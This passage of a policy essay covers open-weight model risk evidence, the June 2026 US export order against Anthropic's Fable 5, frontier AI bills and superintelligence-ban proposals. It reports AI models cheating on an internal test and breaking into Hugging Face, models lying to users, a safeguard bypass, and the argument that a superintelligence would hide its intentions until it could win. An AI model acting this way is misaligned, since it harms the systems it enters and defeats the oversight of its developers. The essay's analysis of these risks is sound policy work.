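The best direct evidence on beginners comes from biology, though it is not specific to open models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic code, using either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance.

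The trial is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, because reading good advice evidently did not replace practice in the lab. But so few people finished that the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit. Open models have improved a great deal since then, and the trial does not show how much they would help a trained biologist.

OpenAI tested an open model more directly before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, as a well-equipped attacker would. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, OpenAI's closed model of the time, and added little to what other open models could already do in biology. This is a proper test of marginal risk, although OpenAI was judging its own product and measured the model's answers, not what people did with them.

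The best evidence on hacking comes from tests of models working alone. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation gave Kimi K3 two tests (CAISI, 2026). In one, Kimi had to develop exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. It scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open model at hacking. Kimi never produced the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target machine. The strongest closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

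The other test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the testers gave the model its initial access. Even so, the two institutes concluded that Kimi could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own. This matters for beginners because starting an attack that a model carries out by itself takes little skill.

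Kimi's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. Kimi therefore adds more for a criminal than the gap in raw ability suggests, because a weaker model that never refuses may be more helpful than a stronger one that refuses.

Criminals do use open models. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike reported in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson. The report shows misuse, but it doesn't show that the open model increased the risk, since the hackers might have succeeded with other tools. Open models can also help defenders. In July, OpenAI's closed models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models, while trying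 to cheat on an internal test. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off the attack, The Decoder reported.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The time lag between closed and open models determines how long defenders have to prepare for a dangerous ability. Until an open model catches up, developers of closed models can limit who uses the ability and give security teams early access.

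Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quoted the UK institute's first public measurement of the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models. The institute found that recent open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than the six to ten months seen through most of 2025. On a set of 70 narrow hacking tests, GLM-5.2 scored closest to a Claude model released 4.3 months earlier. The gap was somewhat longer on multi-step simulated attacks.

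The gap in general ability was probably a little wider in the spring. The US center tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the best American models, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported. That estimate predates Kimi K3, whose high Arena ranking suggests the gap may have narrowed since. The November chip rule may widen it again, but no measurement published so far could show that.

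A gap of four to eight months is long enough to patch a popular browser, but too short to replace the cryptography that protects the internet and much too short to develop a vaccine and distribute it to billions of people.

### Owning a model and giving up control of it

Scott Alexander gave one of the clearest arguments for open weights, though he is neutral on restricting them. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten that open-weight models are the only AI that can truly belong to its user, because a company that rents out a model can change it, restrict it or cut a customer off. He thought that if people come to depend on AI for most of their work, open weights might determine whether they live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". Anthropic's customers experienced a mild version of this dependence in June 2026, when the government made the company withdraw two models.

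Venkatasubramanian told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because researchers can modify and study open models more freely than closed ones. Safety researchers also need this access, since outsiders cannot inspect the internals of a model that a company keeps on its own servers.

Ownership has practical limits for the largest models. Interconnects estimated that running a model of 8 trillion parameters would take roughly 100 specialised chips, at about $10,000 a day. Kimi K3 is about a third of that size, still far too large for a home computer, so most people who use it will rent it from a hosting company, though they can switch between several. According to Willison (2026), Moonshot's licence also requires hosting businesses with more than $20 million in annual revenue to make a separate agreement. The argument from ownership is therefore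 strongest for smaller models that people can run themselves, which are also the least dangerous.

On the other side, releasing weights is irreversible, as the Fifth Circuit said of posting printable gun files. A developer that later discovers a dangerous ability can only publish a safer version and hope people use it. An irreversible release isn't necessarily harmful, since nobody can take back a good textbook either, but a mistake does more damage when it can't be undone. This justifies more testing before release than a closed model needs. Whether the government could lawfully compel that testing may depend on whether weights count as speech.

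### Waiting for a first, limited harm

Alexander expected open weights to prove unsustainable but still opposed fighting them now. He argued in Astral Codex Ten that the public resents making sacrifices to prevent a disaster, then overreacts after a small one. He concluded that people who worry about AI should demand early action only where waiting for the first harm would be too late.

He thought a takeover by superintelligence met that condition, because a sufficiently intelligent AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. There might be no warning, and preparing could take years of research. He didn't think hacking met the condition. Criminals with open models might do billions of dollars of damage, but he was confident that the government would ban open weights long before the internet collapsed.

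Bioterrorism was a harder case. Alexander noted that the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. He also reasoned that AI would make such attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, and that an anthrax mailing that killed two people instead of one would be enough to make the government panic and ban everything. Until then, people would keep the benefits of open models, and those models' defenders could try to prove him wrong.

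The main objection, which Alexander raised himself, is that the first harm may not be small. Bioterrorism is so rare that there might be no attacks during the short period when AI helps only a little. He thought it more likely that attacks would become more frequent as they became deadlier, and that hacking would alarm the public first. But models can improve faster than rare events occur. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes long hacking tasks on which every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models began solving some of them a few months later, and Kimi had solved some by the summer.

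Anthrax is also a poor guide to the worst case because it does not spread from person to person. An attacker who mails twice as much may kill twice as many people. A small release of a contagious virus can grow into a pandemic, so even the first successful attack might not be limited.

A ban after the first harm would also leave attackers with the weights they had already downloaded, even if it stopped new releases and made reputable hosts remove old ones. Officials might not even realise that an open-weight model was involved, because someone who runs a model on a private machine leaves no record with its developer. Waiting is safe only if the models available when the first harm occurs cannot cause a much worse one.

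That condition is plausible for ordinary hacking, where attacks are frequent, companies notice many of them, and defenders can repair systems afterwards. It is much less plausible for contagious diseases. A government could accept Alexander's argument about hacking and still require a test of whether a model helps with pandemic viruses before anyone releases its weights. Developers could usually pass such a test by leaving some virology out of the training data, which would matter little to most people who want to own their AI.

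## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

A model that stays on its developer's computers can be shut down within hours, while nobody can recall one whose weights are public. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that foreign nationals could not use its two most capable models without a licence, and the company switched both off for everyone. The government imposed the controls without a new law, a hearing or a published explanation, and they lasted 18 days.

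### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic had offered its earlier Mythos model only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. On 9 June it released Mythos 5 and a public version of it, Claude Fable 5. eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* described Fable 5 as the first Mythos-class model open to ordinary customers.

The department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. It applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality on short notice, so it disabled both models for all of them. Its other models stayed available.

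Officials were reportedly worried that people could get around Fable's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen evidence of only a narrow bypass, which exposed a few minor flaws that other companies' models could also find. The US and British governments had helped test the safeguards before launch, and no tester had found a way to disable them broadly. Anthropic thought that no developer could yet promise perfect safeguards, and that applying the same standard to everyone would therefore stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

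Anthropic had an interest in calling the problem minor, and outsiders could not check its claim because the letter gave no details. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm, according to S&P Global (2026).

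On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 stayed offline until the department ended the controls on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*). The department reserved the right to reconsider (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

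### How answering a prompt became an export

A company usually checks a public list to find out whether its product needs an export licence, but Fable was not on any such list. A Biden-era rule would have listed the weights of advanced models, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025.

Commerce instead used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explained that the department has often used such letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, sometimes before issuing a public rule. The letter to Anthropic was far broader because it covered every foreign national in the world.

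Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal powers the department relied on. One lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence for exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm thought Fable's reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for concern about military intelligence use, but it knew of no precedent for applying the second power to every foreign person regardless of country. The risk of Chinese military intelligence gaining access does not readily explain why a lawyer in Canada should lose it.

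Commerce then had to show that using Fable involved an export. For foreigners already in the United States, it relied on "deemed exports". If an American company shows controlled technology or source code to an Indian engineer in California, the law can treat the company as having sent it to India. But the rule applies only if the company has released the technology or code to the engineer.

The main dispute is whether answering a prompt releases anything of that kind. A customer sends Fable a question over the internet and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called it a considerable stretch to treat this as a release. The department itself had explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not enough to count as a release. It had also advised that remote use is not an export, and a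 bill in Congress would give it power over remote access. Both facts weaken the legal case for the June order, as they do for the November chip rule.

The government's best answer is that a rival could train its own model on Fable's replies, a practice called distillation. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The essay in Harvard Law Review responded by comparing the replies to object code, the form of a program that a machine executes. The rules on deemed exports exclude object code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct something like the original source from it. Distillation can still do harm, but it requires a great many replies, so it would justify limits on bulk users better than a ban on asking a single question.

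The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that the government could also argue that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to build a controlled item. This argument would avoid the dispute over release, because the customer plainly receives the answer. But it would cover only those answers, and Commerce restricted the models as a whole.

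The order had a stronger legal basis when applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, at least those who work directly with the weights, because they have access to the technology itself. This part of the order also came closest to restricting research. Anthropic could lawfully keep training models, but for two weeks it needed a licence before its foreign researchers could use the latest ones. A longer order of this kind could badly slow a laboratory's work even if it didn't forbid any experiments.

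### The exception for published software and the lawsuit

Export rules generally exempt software that is already public. The Harvard Law Review essay called this a plausible defence for Anthropic, although Fable was public only in that anyone could pay to use it; nobody could download a copy.

The exemption still poses a problem for the government's theory. If answering a prompt releases the model, Anthropic had arguably published Fable by opening it to the public, and if it does not, there was no deemed export to control. Commerce could reply that software counts as published only if people are free to pass it on, which Anthropic's customers could not do with Fable. The exemption would then protect an American developer that gives its weights away more than one that keeps them on its own servers, even though the second can still withdraw its model if something goes wrong.

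Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that the company said it had a contractual right to use Fable and needed it to build and run its platform. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against it. The company argued that the order exceeded the department's powers under export law, and that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", which American sanctions law exempts from control.

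Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, so no judge ruled on its claims. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of its lawyers, who warned that every company building on American AI still faces the same threat. Phil Karn's challenge to the encryption rules had ended in much the same way.

### The case for a free-speech ruling

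Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has called for court cases that would establish frontier AI as protected expression. A constitutional ruling would be harder to undo, because Congress can change an export statute but not the First Amendment. A company that won on constitutional grounds could make officials justify the next order with evidence, whatever law they used. In *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) made the related argument that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk.

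An order like the June one would make a poor test case. Judges usually avoid constitutional questions when they can decide a case on a statute, and the statutory arguments against this order were strong. The government can also end a lawsuit by withdrawing the order, as it did here.

Even if a company got a court to rule on the constitutional question, it might still lose. Courts have not decided whether model weights are speech, and the argument that they are is doubtful. Fable's customers had a better argument, because the order cut them off from text they wanted to read. But the government would reply that it was controlling a hacking tool, not the model's opinions. A court that accepted this would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, and restrictions based on national security often pass that test. The company would then have established that AI is expression, but the government could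 still restrict it. The publisher of the DVD program got a similar result.

A sweeping victory could also endanger the orderly system for blocking unsafe models that Anthropic asked for, unless the court left room for licensing with firm deadlines and prompt review. A challenge based on the statute is therefore the better first step against an order issued under a doubtful reading of export law. Ball's approach would matter more if Congress passed a clear licensing law, because companies could no longer argue that officials lacked the power.

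### Voluntary review that works like a licence

Ten days before the Anthropic letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier AI. It invited developers to give the government access to their models up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Trump had pulled an earlier draft in May, hours before the signing ceremony, over concerns that it would slow American companies in their race with China.

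On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration approved a broad release on 8 July.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing because the government was deciding who could have a new model and when. The think tank reads the order against Anthropic as an implicit threat to other developers. Kessler came close to confirming this in July, when he told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit models whose developers did not follow the executive order's procedure.

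Two cases in one month are weak evidence of a settled system, and OpenAI's delay lasted only 12 days. No law punishes a developer for releasing a model without asking. But a company that has spent billions on a model will hesitate to refuse a request when the same officials have just taken a competitor's product off the market. The system can therefore work like a licence even though developers have no legal duty to apply for one.

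This also explains why courts have not intervened. A developer that agrees to a request has little to challenge, and one that wants its next model approved has a reason not to sue. An article in Just Security had predicted in June that judges would quickly stop any permit system that lacked support in a statute.

The framework's secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge. Under the executive order, government agencies use a classified process to decide which models count as frontier models. The White House shared draft standards with the leading laboratories in July, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and reportedly finished the framework in early August without publishing it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* discussed whether a review could be triggered by a published number, such as a compute threshold,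 or by a classified assessment of what a model can do. A new company approaching the frontier needs to know which applies. A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* pointed out that most employees at AI laboratories lack the security clearance to read classified rules.

Secrecy would also make favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress gave a hypothetical example in which officials name one political party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other's.

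Another writer in Just Security, who supported regulation, welcomed the executive order's plan for a government benchmark that could show when a model's hacking ability had become dangerous, and objected only that the review was voluntary. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also favoured some regulation, but called the June action the "worst version" of licensing because the government acted after the release and without agreed thresholds.

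### Fast action without review

The June order showed that the government can act quickly. It intervened three days after Fable's release, while Congress had spent years debating AI laws. If the danger was real, speed mattered, because criminals can use a new hacking ability as soon as they get it. Suspending a model for 18 days is also much milder than suppressing an article or banning a line of research. Customers lost time and money, but Anthropic could switch the models back on.

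However, nobody has shown that the order prevented an attack, and it took effect quickly only because Anthropic cooperated and controlled the weights. A letter to an American developer that had already published its weights would have achieved little.

The government could act so fast partly because Commerce did not need other departments to agree. Kessler confirmed that it had not sought formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

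The government's history with Anthropic made the lack of review more troubling. In February and March, during a dispute over the use of AI in warfare and mass surveillance, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain and told federal agencies to stop using its products. A judge ruled those measures illegal in August, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). She wrote that "the record is slim" when describing the evidence for them in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

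That ruling does not prove that the June order was retaliation. The Center for American Progress, one of the order's harshest critics, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But the Pentagon case shows why someone outside the department should see the evidence. It also shows that courts can intervene in such a dispute before the final judgment, as the judge did by temporarily blocking the Pentagon's measures.

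Commerce could have suspended Fable on Friday evening and still defended its reasons to a judge the following week, in private if necessary. The Center for American Progress proposes a temporary power of this kind, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president. An order that expired unless a judge renewed it would have kept most of the benefit of acting early and made it harder for officials to use a false alarm against a company they disliked.

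### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte and revised it in November. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft.

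| Proposal | Before training | During development | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A risk framework, but no permission | Independent audits and incident reports, with added scrutiny of AI that helps build its successors | No binding federal safety standard, but the government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | No licence to train, since the licence is for release | Evaluation by independent organisations | Government approval |
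| SAFE AI Act | A safety framework, and possible limits on what goes into training | Government evaluators inside companies, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow, human oversight | Government tests against binding standards, including before a company uses a model internally |

The MONITOR Act would turn the current informal practice into law. Developers would know that they need approval, and officials would have to decide before customers came to depend on a model. The government would still need emergency powers under a licensing system, because someone can find a way around a model's safeguards after officials have approved the model.

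The FRONTIER Act would interfere least with ordinary releases, but its emergency power also covers development. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explained that the July version would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". *The FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) set the threshold for catastrophe at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The bypass that Anthropic described probably would not have met that threshold. The government may have known of something worse, but the bill would have required it to make that case.

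Only the SAFE AI Act would directly limit open-ended capabilities research. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, make companies set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the inputs to development, presumably including computing power. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. These powers go well beyond inspecting products, so a laboratory could have to slow down a promising line of work even if it never planned to sell the result.

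The argument for regulating models inside laboratories is that unreleased models can also do damage. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face during a test in July included one that the company had not released. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out that a rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, covers only systems offered to outsiders and excludes incidents during structured testing. It might therefore miss the kind of accident that OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced. The SAFE AI Act's tests before internal use would address such accidents more directly. But those tests don't by themselves justify a limit on capability growth, which would also delay models that had passed every test.

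The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise due process (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). How much this protects developers will depend on the final text, particularly how soon a court could review an emergency order.

Democrats will control both chambers from January, but without the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed quickly, most of it would take effect 18 months later, in mid-2028 at the earliest. Its emergency power to halt a model would begin almost at once, so for the first 18 months the government could stop a model without binding standards in force for judging it.

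## Proposals to prohibit research toward superintelligence

The SAFE AI Act would let regulators limit how fast AI capabilities grow, but other proposals would stop the most advanced research altogether. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

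The demand for public support would keep the ban in place even if researchers solved every technical safety problem, for as long as most people did not want to live with machines that outthink them. The statement doesn't define superintelligence or say who would enforce the ban. The ban would clearly cover a company that announced it was building superintelligence, but it is unclear whether it would cover a professor who found a cheaper way to train every kind of language model.

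### A draft treaty with limits on chips and training

A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, proposed detailed rules. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the treaty restricts the steps that might lead there, starting with training runs:

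- Above 10^24 operations, nobody may train a model. For further training of models that existed before the treaty, the limit is 10^23.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must disclose its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
- Below 10^22, anyone may train a model without asking.

The prohibition's computing-power threshold is one hundredth of SB 1047's. It would have barred the training of DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using existing models.

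To enforce these limits, governments would monitor chips. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the same computing power in other chips, would have to keep them at a declared site open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their property, but governments would register the chips, update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before any chips moved. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

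The limit of 16 chips comes from calculating how long a prohibited run would take. If the chips run at half their peak speed in a fast, low-precision number format, 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would reach 10^22 operations in a week and 10^24 in two years. With 1,000 chips, reaching 10^24 would take 12 days, so a much looser limit would let a hidden laboratory finish a prohibited run before anyone noticed.

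### Why the treaty also restricts research

Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is necessary here because better algorithms would gradually make the chip limits useless. The number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. If a dangerous model takes 10^24 operations to train today, at that rate it would take 10^22 in a little over four years, which 16 H100s can do in a week without anyone's permission. After ten years, a single H100 could do it in about five hours, so monitoring under a treaty that limited only hardware would eventually have to extend to home computers.

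Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, cut the operations needed by an estimated factor of seven, which is equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A completely different approach to AI might need little computing power.

The threefold trend is weaker support for a research ban than it looks, because it comes from years when researchers could test their ideas in ever larger training runs. A cap on those runs would probably slow algorithmic progress too. Governments could therefore start with chip limits and watch how fast algorithms still improved. This approach would not protect anyone from a sudden discovery, and that risk is the better argument for restricting research from the start.

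The treaty would restrict research that contributes to frontier AI. It defines frontier methods broadly, including model designs, training algorithms and ways of choosing data, but excludes methods that leave a model's weights unchanged, such as writing better prompts. The treaty would make exceptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars. It would also restrict research that makes cheating on the treaty easier, such as methods for training one model across many scattered computers.

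The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. Governments would interview them, encourage whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check approved training runs for unfamiliar techniques, which would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a research ban like this one, but takes no position on which research such a ban should cover.

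### What a company, a professor and a hobbyist could no longer do

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently prohibit developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had safety rules in place, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Landes reported in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations.

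Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but it is still in committee. The day before the bill's launch, President Trump told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence." Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* noted that Trump seemed to be using the word as a new name for AI in general.

| Proposal | Company | Professor | Hobbyist |
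|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | May not develop superintelligence | The same, with no rule for research that only contributes to it | The same, which changes little in practice |
| Draft treaty | May not train above 10^24 operations, develop new frontier methods or keep large chip clusters at undeclared sites | May not study better general training methods, and needs approval for runs above 10^22 | May use existing models and train small ones, but may not do restricted research |
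| Sanders and Casar's bill | May not develop superintelligence, or train above 10^25 operations during the pause | The same, though few universities can afford such runs | The same, which changes little in practice |

The treaty would restrict hobbyists more than its limits on computing power suggest. Someone who found a better general training method on a gaming computer could not lawfully develop it, and presumably could not publish it. That would restrict the core of the freedom to publish software, whereas a company would mainly lose the use of very large machines. In the United States, a ban on publishing methods would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which a treaty cannot override.

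Governments could also agree to slow AI development instead of halting it. In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, used the name "Plan A" for a scenario with enough political will for a strong international agreement. Countries would stop racing, take perhaps ten extra years and spend heavily on safety and security. Companies could continue frontier research, but governments would control the pace.

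### The argument from catastrophic risk

The case for a ban, as Scher and colleagues make it, depends on seven premises:

1. Leading AI companies are trying to build superintelligence and may succeed within years.
2. Nobody knows how to make a superintelligence reliably pursue goals that are safe for people.
3. A superintelligence with other goals could kill or permanently disempower humanity, which would leave no second chance.
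4. Continued research therefore carries a substantial risk of catastrophe.
5. Milder measures, such as safety tests, better defences or waiting for a warning, would not reduce the risk enough.
6. An enforced ban would remove much of the risk.
7. The costs of the ban would be smaller than the harm it prevented.

If all seven are true, governments should prohibit the research until someone has shown how to do it safely.

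The evidence for the second premise is fairly good. Engineers can't write a goal directly into a model's weights. Models have lied to users and cheated on tasks despite their developers' efforts, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. Developers don't have full control of the systems they already sell. The argument also requires that a more capable system would try to disempower people, which this evidence doesn't show.

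The draft treaty relies on expert opinion to estimate the risk, and takes 10% as a working figure for the chance that AI causes human extinction. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if someone builds AI that outperforms people at every task. Most respondents gave a lower figure. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of a civilisation-scale disaster at between 10% and 25%.

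Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, dismisses such proposals as based on "flimsy metrics and emotional speculation". The criticism is partly right, because nobody can check estimates of the risk against past cases, and the well-informed officials who predicted disaster from encryption and from Howard Morland's article were probably wrong. But the people who would build superintelligence are also worried, and proof of the danger could come only after the catastrophe. The evidence is strong enough to reject an estimate of zero, but too weak to establish whether the risk is 10% or 1%.

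The fifth premise gets less attention than it deserves. AI companies hope that AI will soon do much of the safety research, in which case a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to do this research well enough, and that stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. They also point out that governments impose strict rules on nuclear plants for risks hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. That comparison is a better argument for strict regulation than for a ban, since most of those governments license reactors.

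### Weighing the risk against the cost of a ban

The last two premises depend on a comparison. Let p be the probability of catastrophe without a ban, r the share of that risk the ban would remove, and L the loss if the catastrophe happened. On the other side, let B be the benefits people forgo, F the freedom they lose and E the harm that enforcement might cause. A ban is worthwhile if

p × r × L > B + F + E

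The table shows this calculation for a 20-year ban, using invented numbers and counting everything in lives. In this example, the ban delays medical advances that would save 5 million people a year, the lost freedom counts as equivalent to 10 million deaths, and enforcement has a 1% chance of leading to a war that kills a billion people.

| Input | Worried estimate | Sceptical estimate |
|---|---|---|
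| p, probability of catastrophe | 10% | 1% |
| r, share of the risk removed | 50% | 20% |
| L, lives lost in the catastrophe | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| **Expected lives saved by the ban** | **400 million** | **16 million** |
| B, benefits forgone | 100 million | 100 million |
| F, freedom lost | 10 million | 10 million |
| E, risks from enforcement | 10 million | 10 million |
| **Total cost** | **120 million** | **120 million** |

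At the same costs, the ban is easily justified on the worried estimate but falls well short on the sceptical one. It is worthwhile only if p × r, the risk multiplied by the fraction of it that the ban removes, is above 1.5%. A ban that halved the risk would be justified if the risk were above 3%, whereas one that removed only a fifth would need a risk above 7.5%. The result can therefore depend on whether the risk is closer to the 10% that some experts estimate or the 1% that others do, and on how well the ban would work.

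The share removed, r, can be negative. If a ban stopped careful developers while a reckless one carried on in secret, it would make catastrophe more likely, and a high p would be an argument against the ban.

Counting the benefits of superintelligence could also reverse the result. AI able to kill everyone might also be able to cure most diseases. About 60 million people die every year, and if superintelligence would prevent 50 million of those deaths, a 20-year ban would lead to a billion more deaths, far more than the 400 million it was expected to prevent. A five-year ban would lead to only 250 million more and could still be worthwhile if five years were enough to halve the risk. Scher and colleagues doubt that five years would be enough, and want governments to prepare for a halt that might last decades.

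Some people add the loss of all future generations to L, which makes almost any reduction in risk look worthwhile. But they would then also have to count the harm a prohibition could do to future generations, because a world government that used its control of AI to rule permanently could ruin their lives.

The value placed on freedom hardly affects the outcome. Multiplying it by ten, to the equivalent of 100 million lives, would change neither conclusion, which is one reason many people distrust this way of reasoning about rights.

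### Endangering people who have not agreed to it

A right gives little protection if it can be overridden whenever a restriction is expected to do more good than harm. But people who take rights seriously can still support some limits on AI research. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrain a person to prevent harm to others. Nobody has a right to store dynamite in a block of flats, and the neighbours may have it removed before it explodes, because the owner has endangered them without their consent. If the second and third premises are true, a company that trains a superintelligence likewise endangers everyone on earth without their consent.

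People also constantly impose small risks on one another. Road crashes kill about 40,000 Americans a year, roughly one death for every 6,000 licensed drivers, yet hardly anyone thinks that driving violates other people's rights. Anyone who argues for restriction on the basis of rights therefore has to show, with evidence that outsiders can check, that the danger is well above what people ordinarily accept from each other. They don't have to show that disaster is likely. The police may stop a drunk driver even if he would probably get home safely.

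A survey of experts alone would not meet that standard, but repeated findings by independent laboratories that large models tried to escape during tests might.

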